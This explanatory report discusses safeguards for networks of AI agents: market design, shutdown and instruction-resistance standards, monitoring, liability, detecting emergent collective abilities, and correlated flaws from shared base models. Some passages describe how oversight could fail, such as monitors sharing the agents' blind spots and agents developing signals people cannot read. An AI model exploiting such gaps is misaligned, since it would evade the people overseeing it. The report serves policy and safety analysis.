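Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade services. They would keep this market apart from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure, and monitor every connection to them. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof record of its actions. An agent might have to put down a deposit before a risky task and lose it for misconduct. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly, as they do on stock exchanges.

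Prices could also discourage harm. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The market could charge it a high fee, and charge little for adding new, verified information.

The second layer is a minimum standard for each agent, which would have to resist malicious instructions and stop when an authorised person tells it to. If the agent has already passed work to others, the system has to track those tasks and stop them too. The third layer is active monitoring by independent people and software, including practice attacks on whole groups of agents. The fourth is law and regulation, such as insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate.

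Layers of oversight help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently missed a tenth of dangerous events, all four would miss only one event in 10,000. If they had the same blind spot, all four could miss as many as one in ten. Monitoring software built from the same base model as the agents might well share some of their blind spots.

The proposal has other difficulties, several of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is also a risk. People can't approve every action if agents take millions of them. Safety checks cost money, so safer agents could lose business to less safe ones unless buyers pay extra for a safety certificate. Whoever runs the market would have great power over it. Many of the proposed measures don't exist yet.

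Responsibility would be hard to assign when many agents contribute to one harmful result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without identifying which employee was at fault. This approach is easiest to apply when one company owns the agents. If agents with twenty different owners work together for an hour, there is no obvious equivalent of the firm to hold liable.

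They also suggest that a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can control visible transactions but can't see inside one model's reasoning. That seems plausible for agents that exchange readable messages in a market someone controls. It seems less so for agents that meet on the open internet, or that train together and develop signals people can't read, as Shah expected of jointly trained services.

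### How anyone would notice

Developers can run a standard set of tests on a single model and see when it crosses a threshold, but a network of agents may have no such moment. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. Another sign would be what they call an intelligence core, a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information and keep working together.

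Most current teams are probably far from this, since teams in coordination experiments often did worse than a single agent. But those experiments used small teams with fixed designs, and a large network could improve without any developer testing it as a whole.

A theoretical model gives a reason to test the whole group. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes a large population of agents that meet in pairs and each choose to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't coordinate average only 2.5, so they gain by settling into different roles.

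Each agent carries a record of its past choices, and its partner sees a blurred version of it. An agent with a history of going first is more likely to go first again, which strengthens its record. Whether this feedback produces lasting roles depends on a quantity called the loop gain:

*loop gain = persistence of records × agents' ability × clarity of signals × strength of the role*

Differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1 and grow until the agents have stable roles if it is above 1. Suppose the four values are 2, 0.4, 1 and 1, for a gain of 0.8. The company that runs the platform then starts pairing agents with opposite histories, which in this model can double the clarity of signals. The gain rises to 1.6 and roles appear, but tests of individual agents would give the same results as before because no agent has changed.

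If several roles are equally strong, they all appear at the same point, so a small improvement in coordination could have a large and sudden effect. Agents also need some minimum ability. If theirs were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the gain would be only 0.8 even with the best pairing. Puelma Touzel concludes that coordination can't make up for ability below this minimum. But the minimum depends on how noisy the signals are and how long records last, both of which the platform partly controls.

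The model also predicts that agents' records will spread out as the gain approaches 1, in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − gain). The spread is 2 units at a gain of 0.5 and 10 units at 0.9. Someone comparing many agents' records could use this as a warning of the change, if the platform gave them access. Puelma Touzel points out that the company has little reason to give that access. Measures that make the system easier to monitor can make coordination less efficient, and the company bears that loss of efficiency while much of the harm from an undetected change falls on others.

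These results come from a mathematical analysis of a simple game, not from experiments on real AI agents. Stable roles are also far from general intelligence, and the link between them is a hypothesis. Even so, a test that examines agents one at a time can't detect a change in how they work together.

### One flaw in many agents

Narrow agents made from a few base models can all inherit the same fault, even if they look diverse. Suppose a hospital uses 20 agents and each has a 5% chance of some serious hidden flaw. If the flaws occur independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one agent is flawed but almost no chance that all of them are. If the flaw can come only from a base model they all share, there is a 5% chance that all 20 have it and a 95% chance that none does. The average number of flawed agents is one in both cases.

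The difference matters most when agents check each other's work. Two independent agents would both have the flaw 0.25% of the time, while two built on the same base model would both have it 5% of the time. A hospital could get some of the benefit of independence by using a different base model for the checker. The two models still wouldn't be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text and often on the outputs of one another's models.

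One advantage of a shared base is that a single developer can investigate a fault and correct it for everyone. If firms use the model on the developer's servers, an update can reach them the same day. But a firm that has fine-tuned its own copy has to train a new specialist from the corrected base or find its own repair, which can take months, as it did for Harvey's Tenet.

The AI Office can have a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but that won't erase copies that firms have already downloaded. Withdrawing a hosted base model could stop hundreds of services at once, including some that hospitals depend on, so regulators may hesitate. A faulty independent tool is much easier to withdraw because withdrawing it stops only one job.

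The people who notice a fault may also be unable to fix it. A firm that adapts a model sees how it fails in practice but may know little about how the developer trained it. The AI Act requires developers to give such firms information about the model, and the AI Office now has a channel for them to report developers that break the rules.

A shared base is probably better for ordinary faults that users soon notice, since thousands of firms can report them and one developer can do most of the repair. Independent systems offer more protection against a rare, serious flaw that stays hidden until it affects everyone. Regulators could require independent systems only where a simultaneous failure would be disastrous, such as in hospitals and power grids.

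### What it would cost to favour narrow systems

A government could favour narrow systems by taxing broad ones, making their developers strictly liable or banning them from some kinds of work. The cost to users would depend on how well specialists do the same work and how much mistakes cost. In the hypothetical hospital at the start of this report, requiring the specialist would save money as long as a wrong code cost less than 80 cents. If a wrong code cost $100, the rule would cost the hospital an extra $9.92 a note, or nearly $1 million a year if it handled 100,000 notes annually.

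Such a rule would have little downside in weather forecasting, chess and perhaps high-volume document review, where specialists already do well. It would have a larger downside for open-ended clinical questions, where the independent evidence tends to favour general models, and for long projects in which each step depends on the last. But firms already have a reason to choose specialists where they are better value, so the rule would mostly change decisions where specialists are worse. The average loss per changed decision would therefore be larger than a comparison across all tasks suggests.

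A hospital that buys a broad agent considers its own bills and mistakes, but not the chance that the same model helps someone attack another hospital. If that risk is large, a rule restricting broad agents might be justified even where it makes each task more expensive. None of the evidence on the efficiency of generalist agents measures that risk.

The cost would also change over time, because a specialist's advantage can disappear within months, as Composer 2.5's did. A law based on one year's comparison could soon cost much more than lawmakers expected. A rule that listed particular uses and came up for regular review would be easier to correct than a general preference for narrow systems.

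Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as narrow. If a narrow job were enough, most firms could comply by putting restrictions around a general model. That would be cheap and would limit what users could ask for, but the model would keep its other abilities. Requiring the model itself to lack those abilities could make the safety benefit greater. However, developers would then have to remove skills reliably or train without broad data, and in fields that depend on language they can't yet do either without risking worse performance.
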